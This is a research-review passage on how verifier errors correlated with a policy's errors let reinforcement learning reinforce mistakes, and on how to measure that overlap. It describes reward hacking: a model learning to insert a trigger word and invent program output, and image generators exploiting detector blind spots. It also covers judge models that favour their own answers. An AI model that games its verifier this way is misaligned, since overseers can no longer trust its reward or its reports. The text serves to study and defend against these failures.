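Egashira and colleagues tested systematic verifier errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Both started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier. The researchers then planted one type of error at a time in the verifier.

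| What the faulty verifier does | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random, or rejects 50% of right ones | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
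| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm here because the models could avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. An image generator can't avoid rejection this way if the tool rejects the object that the prompt requires.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model added the word and still did the sum, but with "python" it wrote something like a program and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many three-token triggers. Triggers that were already frequent led to collapse if they came with worse answers and to a plateau if they came with better ones. Rare triggers that came with worse answers disappeared.

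These results show that the condition for growth needs refining, because a policy's attempts at a right answer sometimes fail. At the start, doing the arithmetic was rewarded about 20% of the time, while writing "python" was rewarded every time. A mistake can therefore spread even if the verifier never rejects a right answer, as long as making the mistake is rewarded more reliably than attempting the right answer.

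The near misses, such as accepting a scooter as a motorcycle, are the closest match to shared perceptual errors. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave. All the outputs in a group then got the same reward, so the rewards gave the model nothing more to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues next halved the range of accepted near misses, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The verifier now made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, so the initial error rate did not predict the outcome. The researchers suggest that the models learned to overestimate or underestimate because the range was one-sided. This bias would help an imprecise model, because the right answer lies at the edge of the accepted range and aiming for the middle leaves more room for error.

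Using an accurate verifier on one training step in ten was enough to prevent most of the harm from the errors that had caused a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and also learned to answer correctly. The faulty verifier then approved every answer, so the models could learn only from the steps that used the accurate one.

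### Errors that a real test suite already had

Planted errors are easier to exploit than many natural ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the tests that come with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained one group of models with these tests as the reward and another on the same tasks with a stricter set of about 105 tests per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, starting from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

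Shared errors did not become more common during training. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error. In two other model families, the share of such programs was flat or fell. On new tasks, the models trained with the weak tests finished 0.2 percentage points behind, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on that gap.

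Zhang audited all 2,821 programs in the main experiment that the verifier accepted but stricter tests rejected, and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed the stricter tests for reasons such as faulty tests or an unusual convention. Samples from the untrained models already contained the same kinds of wrong output, so training did not introduce them.

The condition for growth explains much of this, because a wrong program that passes receives the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't make either more common relative to the other. The exception is a group in which every accepted program is wrong, because training then reinforces only mistakes. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, depending on the model family.

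Zhang's result is a good reason not to assume that every shared error will spread. But it covers only small models and short training runs, and unit tests probably reject fewer correct answers than object detectors do.

### Training an image generator on a detector

The study of image generators by Hong and colleagues is closer to the tools in question. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

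- HPS, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer
- Grounding DINO, which checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

They tracked eight measures during training. With Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward, its own score rose steadily, while scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. With HPS, preference and aesthetic scores rose, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and the measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains.

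Training with the HPS reward produced pictures with vivid, oversaturated colours, and the other two single rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested reward models on their 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one flawed one. A tie counts as half a correct answer in the accuracy column.

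| Reward model | Prefers clean | Tie | Prefers flawed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B to say whether a picture contains unrealistic defects and uses the probability of "no" as the score. The prompt's wording came from an automatic search that used about 200 example pictures. At each step, a program collected pictures that the current wording misjudged, had a language model rewrite the prompt in response, and kept the best versions.

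They added this score to each of the original rewards and had GPT-4o rate the realism of the resulting pictures from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | Janus-Pro 1B: alone / with ArtifactReward | Janus-Pro 7B: alone / with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 / 0.56 | 0.52 / 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.64 |
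| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.65 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case but sometimes lowered the aesthetic score. The evidence that the original rewards did harm is less consistent, since training on Grounding DINO alone lowered realism for the larger generator but raised it for the smaller one. GPT-4o may also miss some defects, so human votes would have been stronger evidence.

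### Shared errors or plain insensitivity

Hong and colleagues call the malformed objects a systematic blind spot of current rewards. The results suggest that Grounding DINO is simply insensitive to them. It scored most of the pairs as ties, and when the scores differed, it usually gave the clean picture the higher score.

A reward with those preferences should, if anything, push slightly away from defects. The malformed objects probably persisted because the reward barely penalized them. Some may also be a side effect of making objects easier to detect, since a second copy gives the detector another chance to find the object. MANIQA, however, scored the flawed picture higher in 122 of 202 pairs, which would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Training on it could therefore actively select for defects.

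The study doesn't show that Janus-Pro and Grounding DINO make the same mistakes for a common reason. Testing that would require running the detector on comparable defects from several generators, as with lenient VLM graders.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A second detector would probably accept the same warped racket, but ArtifactReward helped because it checks for something different.

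### Why averaging verifiers leaves common errors in place

A developer might hope to avoid all this by training against several verifiers at once. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what averaging can achieve. Suppose there are m verifiers whose errors each have variance σ², with an average correlation of ρᵥ between any two. The error of their average score then has variance

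σ² · (1/m + ((m − 1)/m) · ρᵥ).

If the verifiers' errors are independent, the variance of their average error shrinks towards zero as the number of verifiers, m, grows. If the correlation between their errors, ρᵥ, is 0.5, four verifiers reduce the variance from σ² to 0.625σ², and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5σ². Some researchers therefore report a panel's effective number of votes instead of its size.

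To see why, split each verifier's error into a part c that all of them share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/m

expected disagreement = ((m − 1)/m) · Var(u).

Averaging reduces only the second part, and c does not appear in the disagreement. If every verifier scores a picture of a warped racket one point too high, their scores are the same as if the picture were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality.

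Searching for a high score makes the common part more important. If a program picks the best of K candidates, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

√(2v · ln K)

on average, where v is the variance of the average error. The bound leaves out any constant offset and assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. For 32 candidates and ρᵥ at 0.5, it is 2.63σ with one verifier, 2.08σ with four and 1.86σ with an unlimited number. The result covers choosing from a limited set of candidates, and Afrin and Shihab point out that it need not hold when the policy itself keeps changing.

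Their measurements show a small benefit from combining judges. They had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct one for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct candidate. A panel of five did better than a single judge by 2.8 percentage points on average, and its scores were less inflated. No more elaborate way of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average. The model that generated the answers was very weak, which limits how far these results apply elsewhere.

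The method of combining yes-or-no verdicts can matter more. Suppose three verifiers with the acceptance rates of the worked example always agree about shared errors but reject correct outputs independently of one another.

| Reward | Right outputs accepted | Shared errors accepted | Shared errors after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three verdicts | 90.0% (average) | 98% | 26% |
| Majority vote | 97.2% | 98% | 7% |
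| All three must accept | 72.9% | 98% | 96% |

Requiring all three tools to accept an output gives by far the worst result, though it looks like the most careful choice. It rejects more right outputs but no more shared errors. A majority vote also misses the shared errors, but it corrects most of the false rejections that helped them spread. This benefit disappears if the three tools reject the same right outputs, as detectors may do when their training data lacks the same rare objects.

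### Several checks on one judge model

Different rewards can come from the same verifier. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train image generators with four kinds of signal: a prediction of human preference, a check that the picture contains what the prompt requests, a penalty for unwanted additions, and a check for known forms of reward hacking.

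All four rewards rely on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. The preference reward is a version fine-tuned on about 5 million human votes, and the unmodified model answers the questions for the other three. Gemini models wrote the lists of requirements, so a misreading of the prompt may come from Gemini rather than Qwen. But if Qwen3.6 cannot detect a defect, the three question-based checks will all miss it, and the preference reward may well miss it too.

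The recipe still worked well. In blind votes on Arena, a public site where people compare pictures from different models, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 rating points and Ideogram-4 gained about 20. These votes are good evidence of overall improvement because they do not depend on Qwen's ability to interpret images.

After the first stage of training, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the FLUX model and found two recurring problems. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style. They added a detector for each problem. When a detector finds its problem, the picture loses any positive preference reward, but passing earns nothing extra. According to a Gemini judge, the resulting model beat the original FLUX 63% of the time, compared with 53% for a model trained with the detectors' scores added to the reward.

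The veto stops the policy from earning points just by satisfying the detectors, but it can act only on problems that Qwen3.6 recognises. The second stage alone did no better overall than the first, with a win rate of 63.5% compared with 64.2%. Ban and colleagues got their best result, 66.0%, by averaging the weights of the models from the two stages.

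## How to measure the correlation between verifier and policy errors

A developer who trains a policy against a verifier can't tell from a rising reward how many of the policy's mistakes the verifier accepts. Measuring this requires the policy's outputs, human labels for them, and mistakes from other sources for comparison. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, also recommends testing a verifier on the policy's own outputs, because the verifier's errors shift as the policy improves.

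### A protocol

For a VLM that describes photographs and a detector that checks it, the measurement could go as follows:

1. Sample the policy's descriptions of the kind of images it will meet in use, with extra images of rare objects. Split each description into claims that a person can check, such as "there is a fork on the table".
2. Have at least two people label each claim right, wrong or ambiguous, without seeing the detector's verdict.
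3. Run the detector with its usual threshold. For each claim, record the image, the object, the human label and the verdict.
4. Collect wrong claims about similar images and objects from other models or from people, and run the detector on those too.
5. Compare the share of wrong claims that the detector accepts from each source, separately for common and rare objects, with confidence intervals.
6. Repeat the measurement on fresh outputs during training.

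The labellers shouldn't see the verifier's verdicts, because a box marked "fork" around a knife could persuade them that it is a fork. Labels from another model are cheaper, but if that model also mistakes the knife for a fork, the error isn't counted. Wrong labels can also make two systems' errors look more correlated than they are. If an annotator overlooks a person behind glass, a policy and a detector that both find the person appear to share a mistake.

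The wrong claims from other sources show whether the detector accepts too many wrong claims from every source or only from this policy. These claims should be about as hard as the policy's own mistakes. A detector will easily reject a false claim that there is an elephant in a kitchen, but that doesn't show whether it would mistake a knife for a fork. For an image generator, the comparison set is wrong images that other generators produced from the same prompts.

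Suppose the developer collects 100 wrong claims from the policy and 100 from other models. The numbers below are invented, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Policy's errors accepted | Other models' errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 18 of 60, or 30% (20–43%) | 15 of 60, or 25% (16–37%) |
| Rare objects | 28 of 40, or 70% (55–82%) | 16 of 40, or 40% (26–55%) |

On common objects, the 5-point difference could easily be chance. On rare objects, the detector is a weak check even on other models' errors, accepting 40% of them, and it accepts 70% of the policy's. The interval for that 30-point difference runs from about 9 to 51 points, so the detector probably shares some of this policy's mistakes, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

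The first column matters even when the two columns agree. All nine VLMs that Luo and colleagues tested missed the same 73 edited photographs. If one of these models were the policy and the other eight supplied the comparison, a verifier that also missed those 73 would accept the wrong answers from all nine models, and the difference between the columns would be zero.

Labelling takes the most work. In 1,000 labelled claims, a policy that is wrong 10% of the time yields 100 mistakes, but one that is wrong 2% of the time yields only 20. If ten of the mistakes are about rare objects and the detector accepts six of them, the confidence interval for its acceptance rate runs from 31% to 83%. Claims about the same photograph often go wrong together, so the developer should calculate intervals by resampling whole images instead of single claims.

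### The protocol applied to medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied much of this protocol to VLMs that check answers about medical images. Six open VLMs answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged every wrong answer from all six models, without knowing which model had written it. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

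A verifier may have a high acceptance rate because it is lenient, or because some models' mistakes are more convincing than others'. To account for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model of the odds of acceptance (the accepted share divided by the rejected share), with separate terms for the verifier, the model that wrote the answer, the dataset and the question. A further term measures how the odds change when a verifier judges its own mistake.

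| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If a verifier accepts half of comparable mistakes by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means almost 90%.

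A model might also favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, models preferred their own answers 7.1 points more strongly when those answers were wrong (interval 2.2 to 12.0), but the gap was 26 points for Gemma, about 1 for Qwen3-VL and −7 for Phi-4. So for some of these models, a general preference for their own answers could explain most of the effect.

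A language model labeled each answer by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer. An expert who hadn't seen these labels agreed with 98 of 100, but the expert also worked from the reference answers, so any mistakes in those remain in the labels. If a reference answer is wrong and a model's answer is right, the model's approval of its own answer counts as a false acceptance.

The study shows that the protocol can distinguish shared errors from leniency, given enough verdicts. It doesn't show how large the effect is for a separate verifier tool, because the policy and verifier were the same network whenever a model judged its own errors.

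### Error consistency

If both systems judge one fixed list of items, a developer can also measure how far their errors coincide. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency*, which applies Cohen's kappa, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), to records of right and wrong answers. The observed agreement pₒ is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. With accuracies a₁ and a₂, the agreement expected by chance is

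pₑ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap only by chance, and 1 means that they fall on exactly the same items.

In the earlier example of overlapping errors, both systems err on 60 of 1,000 items, each errs alone on 40, and both are right on 860. They are both right or both wrong on 920 items, so pₒ is 0.92. Both accuracies are 0.9, so pₑ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and κ is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. The correlation ρ from the formula for shared errors has the same value, because κ equals ρ whenever the two systems have the same error rate.

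Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with 16 image classifiers, all trained on the ImageNet photographs. The test pictures were silhouettes, line drawings, and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On all three sets, the classifiers' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were, even when the classifiers had different architectures. On two of the three sets, the consistency between classifiers and people was close to zero. This is a good reason to have people provide the labels, since a person is more likely than another network to notice what a network misses. Because all the classifiers had the same training set, we can't tell from this study whether different training images would have made their errors less alike.

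The measure has several weaknesses. It doesn't reveal why errors coincide. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, rewrites the formula as

κ = 2 · Cov/(1 − pₑ),

where Cov is the covariance between the two records. On this reading, κ measures whether two systems find the same items hard, so a developer should calculate it, like ρ, separately for common and rare objects.

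κ also counts every kind of error. If the list mixes true and false claims, two systems that reject the same true claims get a high κ even if they never accept the same false one. A developer who cares about false acceptances should calculate it on false claims only.

When the accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. With error rates of 10% for the policy and 2% for the tool, for example, it is only 0.31 even if every error of the tool coincides with one of the policy's. If one system makes no errors at all, κ is 0 whatever the other does. Gorbett and colleagues deal with the same problem in ρ by dividing it by the largest value that the error rates allow,

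ρ_max = (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂)/√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In this example ρ and ρ_max are both 0.43, so the ratio is 1, which correctly signals complete overlap.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) models one system as copying the other's result, right or wrong, on a share of the items and being right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two systems are equally accurate, κ is the share copied, so a developer would see a κ of 0.56 if the tool copied the policy on 56% of the items.

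Klein and colleagues also show how imprecise κ is. They calculate a 95% confidence interval by drawing many random samples of the test items, with replacement and each as large as the original test, then calculating κ for each sample and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. In their simulations, the intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. When they recalculated published comparisons between vision models and people, many of the reported differences between models were no longer statistically significant.

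For the example with 1,000 items, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.47 to 0.64. If only 100 of the items concerned rare objects, with errors in the same proportions, their interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.83. That interval is too wide for a developer to tell whether the overlap on rare objects was modest or almost complete.

### Counting different mistakes as disagreement

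Error consistency treats two wrong answers as a match even if they differ. If the policy labels a knife as a fork and the tool labels it as a spoon, both are wrong, but the tool would still reject the policy's claim.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a version of kappa for multiple-choice questions that distinguishes these cases and uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. For one question, the observed agreement is

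p₁(A) · p₂(A) + p₁(B) · p₂(B) + …,

where p₁(A) is the probability that one model gives to option A, and p₂(A) is the other model's. A program averages this over all questions to get cₒ. If q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and each question has k options, then

cₑ = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(k − 1)

κₚ = (cₒ − cₑ)/(1 − cₑ).

Suppose the object is a knife, and the policy gives 0.7 to "fork", 0.2 to "knife" and 0.1 to "spoon". A tool that gives 0.6 to "fork", 0.3 to "knife" and 0.1 to "spoon" has an observed agreement of 0.49 with the policy. If the tool instead gave 0.1 to "fork" and 0.6 to "spoon", it would be just as wrong, but the agreement would fall to 0.19.

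Goel and colleagues compared the measure with the verdicts of nine language models that judged 39 models' answers to open questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Across all nine judges, models that resembled the judge got higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

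They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A developer who replaces a verifier with a stronger one should therefore measure the overlap again, because more shared mistakes may offset some of the benefit of higher accuracy. These results come from text models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 generation, so the size of the trend may differ today.

κₚ is hard to apply to a narrow tool because the tool's scores may not be probabilities over the possible answers. A detector scores each phrase separately, so its scores for "fork", "knife" and "spoon" needn't add up to 1. The developer can instead give probability 1 to the tool's top answer, but for yes-or-no claims this produces error consistency again. κₚ also treats uncertainty as disagreement. If two copies of one model gave each answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 0.5, their κₚ would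 be 0, although they behave identically.

### Agreement when both are wrong

A simpler measure is how often the two systems give the same answer on items they both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this rate for every pair of models on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
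|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models agreed more when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for those factors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a developer who looked only at the companies would have assumed the models were independent.

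Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes many of these cases to an attractive wrong option. Two unrelated systems could both choose such an option.

Kim and colleagues also show what such agreement does to scores. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and marks another model's answer as correct if the two match. The judge gives undeserved credit when both make the same mistake, and withholds credit when the other model is right and the judge is wrong. The error in the score is therefore

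inflation = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

The following example uses invented numbers. The judge gets 150 of 1,000 questions wrong. When either model also gets one of these wrong, it gives the same answer as the judge 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Model right, judge wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 110 | 60 |
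| Both wrong with the same answer | 66 | 36 |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 62.6% | 84.6% |

The gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 22. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend checking each pair of model and judge against correct answers. A VLM that grades descriptions against what it sees should have the same problem, since it can't credit the policy for an object it misses.

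The rate at which the verifier and policy agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often both are wrong. They could agree on every joint mistake and make only three. This rate is also useless for yes-or-no claims, which have only one wrong answer, so it is always 100%. It suits OCR tools and object naming, where many wrong answers are possible.

### Effective votes

For a panel of verifiers, a developer may want one number instead of a correlation for every pair. If n verifiers have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of effective votes is

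n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent verifiers whose average score would vary as much as the panel's. It equals n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel had

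9/(1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.18

effective votes, with an interval from 2.07 to 2.31. Five judges already give 1.96, and no number of judges with this correlation could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

The formula assumes that all pairs have about the same correlation. Kohli checked this with a calculation that doesn't need the assumption and got 2.16. The study attributes only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall to difficult items. But it measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and items that are hard for models may be easy for people, so the true share could be larger.

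VLMs show a similar pattern. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions about images and found that together they amounted to 2.5 to 3.6 effective votes. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was right.

The number of effective votes describes how the panel's members relate to each other, not to the policy. Three detectors could be independent of one another even though each shares a different third of the policy's mistakes. Three nearly identical detectors would count as about one vote, but they might still catch most of the policy's mistakes if their own mistakes are different.

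### A lower bound without labels

All these measures need correct answers, which are often missing once a system is in use. Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some shared errors without them. They write pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor*, because the true rate of shared errors can't be lower.

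A model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the paper calls a flip. Checking for consistency doesn't reveal this error, because the two answers are consistent with each other. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of these, the floor is 6% and the true rate is 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher figure can be certified from the verdicts alone. When two models both accept one claim of a pair and both reject the other, they may both be right or both be wrong about the two claims, and the verdicts would be the same in either case. The only certain upper limit is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

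They tested 15 open language models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical inference and film reviews, and four of them allowed complementary claims. For each model they used two kinds of verdict: the model's own probability of answering yes, and the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations.

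With the models' own answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything, which makes contradictions common. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that the answers were positive as often as the probes' verdicts, the floor accounted for 30% to 78%. With probes, which were trained on both claims of each pair, it accounted for only 5% to 39% on three of the four datasets. A low floor doesn't show that shared errors are rare, because a system that answers consistently has a floor near zero however often it is wrong.

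On the same three datasets, after the adjustment, 8% to 37% of what two models' answers both accepted was false. The lower bound on this share that could be certified without labels was 2% to 11%.

Probes also reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. This came from better accuracy, since the overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4% while the excess over chance hardly changed (4.0% to 3.7%).

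The floor shows that shared errors exist but not where the rest of them are. To find these, the researchers trained a classifier to pick out false claims among those that two probes had accepted. It scored a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar data, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets. Using both models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone. A good probe trained simply to recognise truth reached 90%, so a more accurate probe was the best way to find shared errors.

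### Why choosing another model family changed little

A common precaution is to take the policy and the verifier from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs within and across families, using two types of probe.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Shared errors, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
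| Shared errors, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The correlation fell with both types of probe, but the rate of shared errors fell slightly with one and rose slightly with the other. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs. They were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. Among the other three families, the rate of shared errors still fell by only about one percentage point with one probe and not at all with the other. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the researchers could predict little about a particular pair from its families.

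The formula for shared errors explains why. Suppose both systems accept 20% of false claims. The overlap expected by chance is 4%, whether or not they come from the same model family. A same-family correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 percentage points, while a cross-family correlation of 0.26 adds 4.2, so switching families reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping a same-family verifier but lowering its false acceptance rate from 20% to 15% would reduce them slightly more, to 8.1%.

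Correlation matters more when both systems are accurate, because they would then rarely make the same error by chance. If both accept 5% of false claims, the same drop in correlation lowers shared errors from 2.0% to 1.5%, which removes a quarter of them instead of a sixth. A good detector that checks a good VLM on everyday objects is closer to this case, so independence could help more there than it did for these language models.

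Model family is also only a rough guide to how much two models differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) chose panels of models by a measured diversity score and compared them with other panels of similar ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the gain was mostly small. It ranged from 0.2 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions to 4.3 fewer on the hardest benchmark, where the diverse panels also left more questions unanswered.

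### Paired claims for a detector

The consistency floor could also work for images. The following is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published test.

A developer collects 200 photographs that each show one cup and one plate side by side. An open-vocabulary detector receives the phrases "cup left of the plate" and "cup right of the plate" separately, and accepts a phrase if it draws a box with enough confidence. The VLM policy answers a question about each phrase. Suppose the detector accepts both phrases for 50 photographs and the policy accepts both for 30, with 24 photographs in common. The two systems then share an error on at least 24 of the 200 photographs, or 12%.

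Exactly one phrase has to be true for each photograph. If the cup stands directly behind the plate, both phrases may be false. The number of false phrases then no longer equals the number of photographs, so the floor is no longer a share of the false phrases. Someone has to remove such pictures, and that person could record the correct side with almost no extra effort. The method saves more work if a program composes the scenes and guarantees that the objects are side by side.

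Many tools can't give such contradictory answers. GenEval's program compares the centres of two boxes, and one centre can't be both left and right of the other. An OCR tool returns one string, which can't match both "OPEN" and "OPEM". For these tools, the floor would be zero and every shared error would be a flip. The method suits detectors that receive whole phrases and VLMs that answer questions, but even there it would miss a detector that mistakes a bowl for the cup and consistently reports the wrong side.

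### Direct measurements on narrow tools

No published study appears to have applied the full protocol to an object detector, an OCR tool or a captioner that checks a separate policy. For detectors, the nearest result comes from the grader by Elfatairy and colleagues, which accepted 12% of the pooled mistakes of several image generators.

For captioners, the evidence is a few examples. Koyama and colleagues show a caption in which DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun. DeepSeek-VL2 scored this caption 0.94, 0.12 above its average for its own captions, while most of the other graders scored it below their averages. LLaVA-1.5 did the same after mistaking rice crispy balls for marshmallows. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate models' preference for their own captions, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

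OCR provides the closest thing to a direct count of shared errors. Chung and Wang (2026), in *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR*, trained three VLMs and a small text recogniser to read Manchu, an endangered language once used at the Chinese court. On 753 words from historical documents, the two most accurate VLMs made 28 and 32 errors and the recogniser made 34. All three misread seven of the same words, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, and they gave the same wrong reading for six of them.

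The published counts also give the overlap between pairs of readers. The three error sets cover 73 different words, so the three pairs have 28 overlaps in total, compared with about 4 by chance. The average correlation is therefore about 0.27. If the small recogniser checked the better VLM, it would confirm at least six of the VLM's 28 mistakes, or 21%. The three readers were trained on the same collections of word images, which may have raised the overlap. It was still low enough for a majority vote to cut the errors from 28 to 13, so this panel did much better relative to its best member than the panel Kohli tested.

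*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared five VLMs with two conventional OCR engines on printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The two kinds of system made different types of error. In Greek, accents and similar marks accounted for 37% to 57% of the VLMs' errors but only 16% to 17% of the engines'. All seven systems misread the same 13 of about 17,000 Greek words and the same 946 of about 33,000 Arabic words. Given the published error rates, we would expect fewer than one such word by chance in Greek and at most about 400 in Arabic.

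These counts include words that are hard to read, and they don't show how often the systems returned the same wrong word. If an OCR engine and the VLM misread a word differently, their disagreement would alert a developer to the mistake.

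## How to build a verifier that fails differently

Dividing the formula for shared errors by p₁ gives the share of the policy's mistakes that a tool accepts:

FA/p₁ = p₂ + ρ · √(p₂(1 − p₂)) · √((1 − p₁)/p₁).

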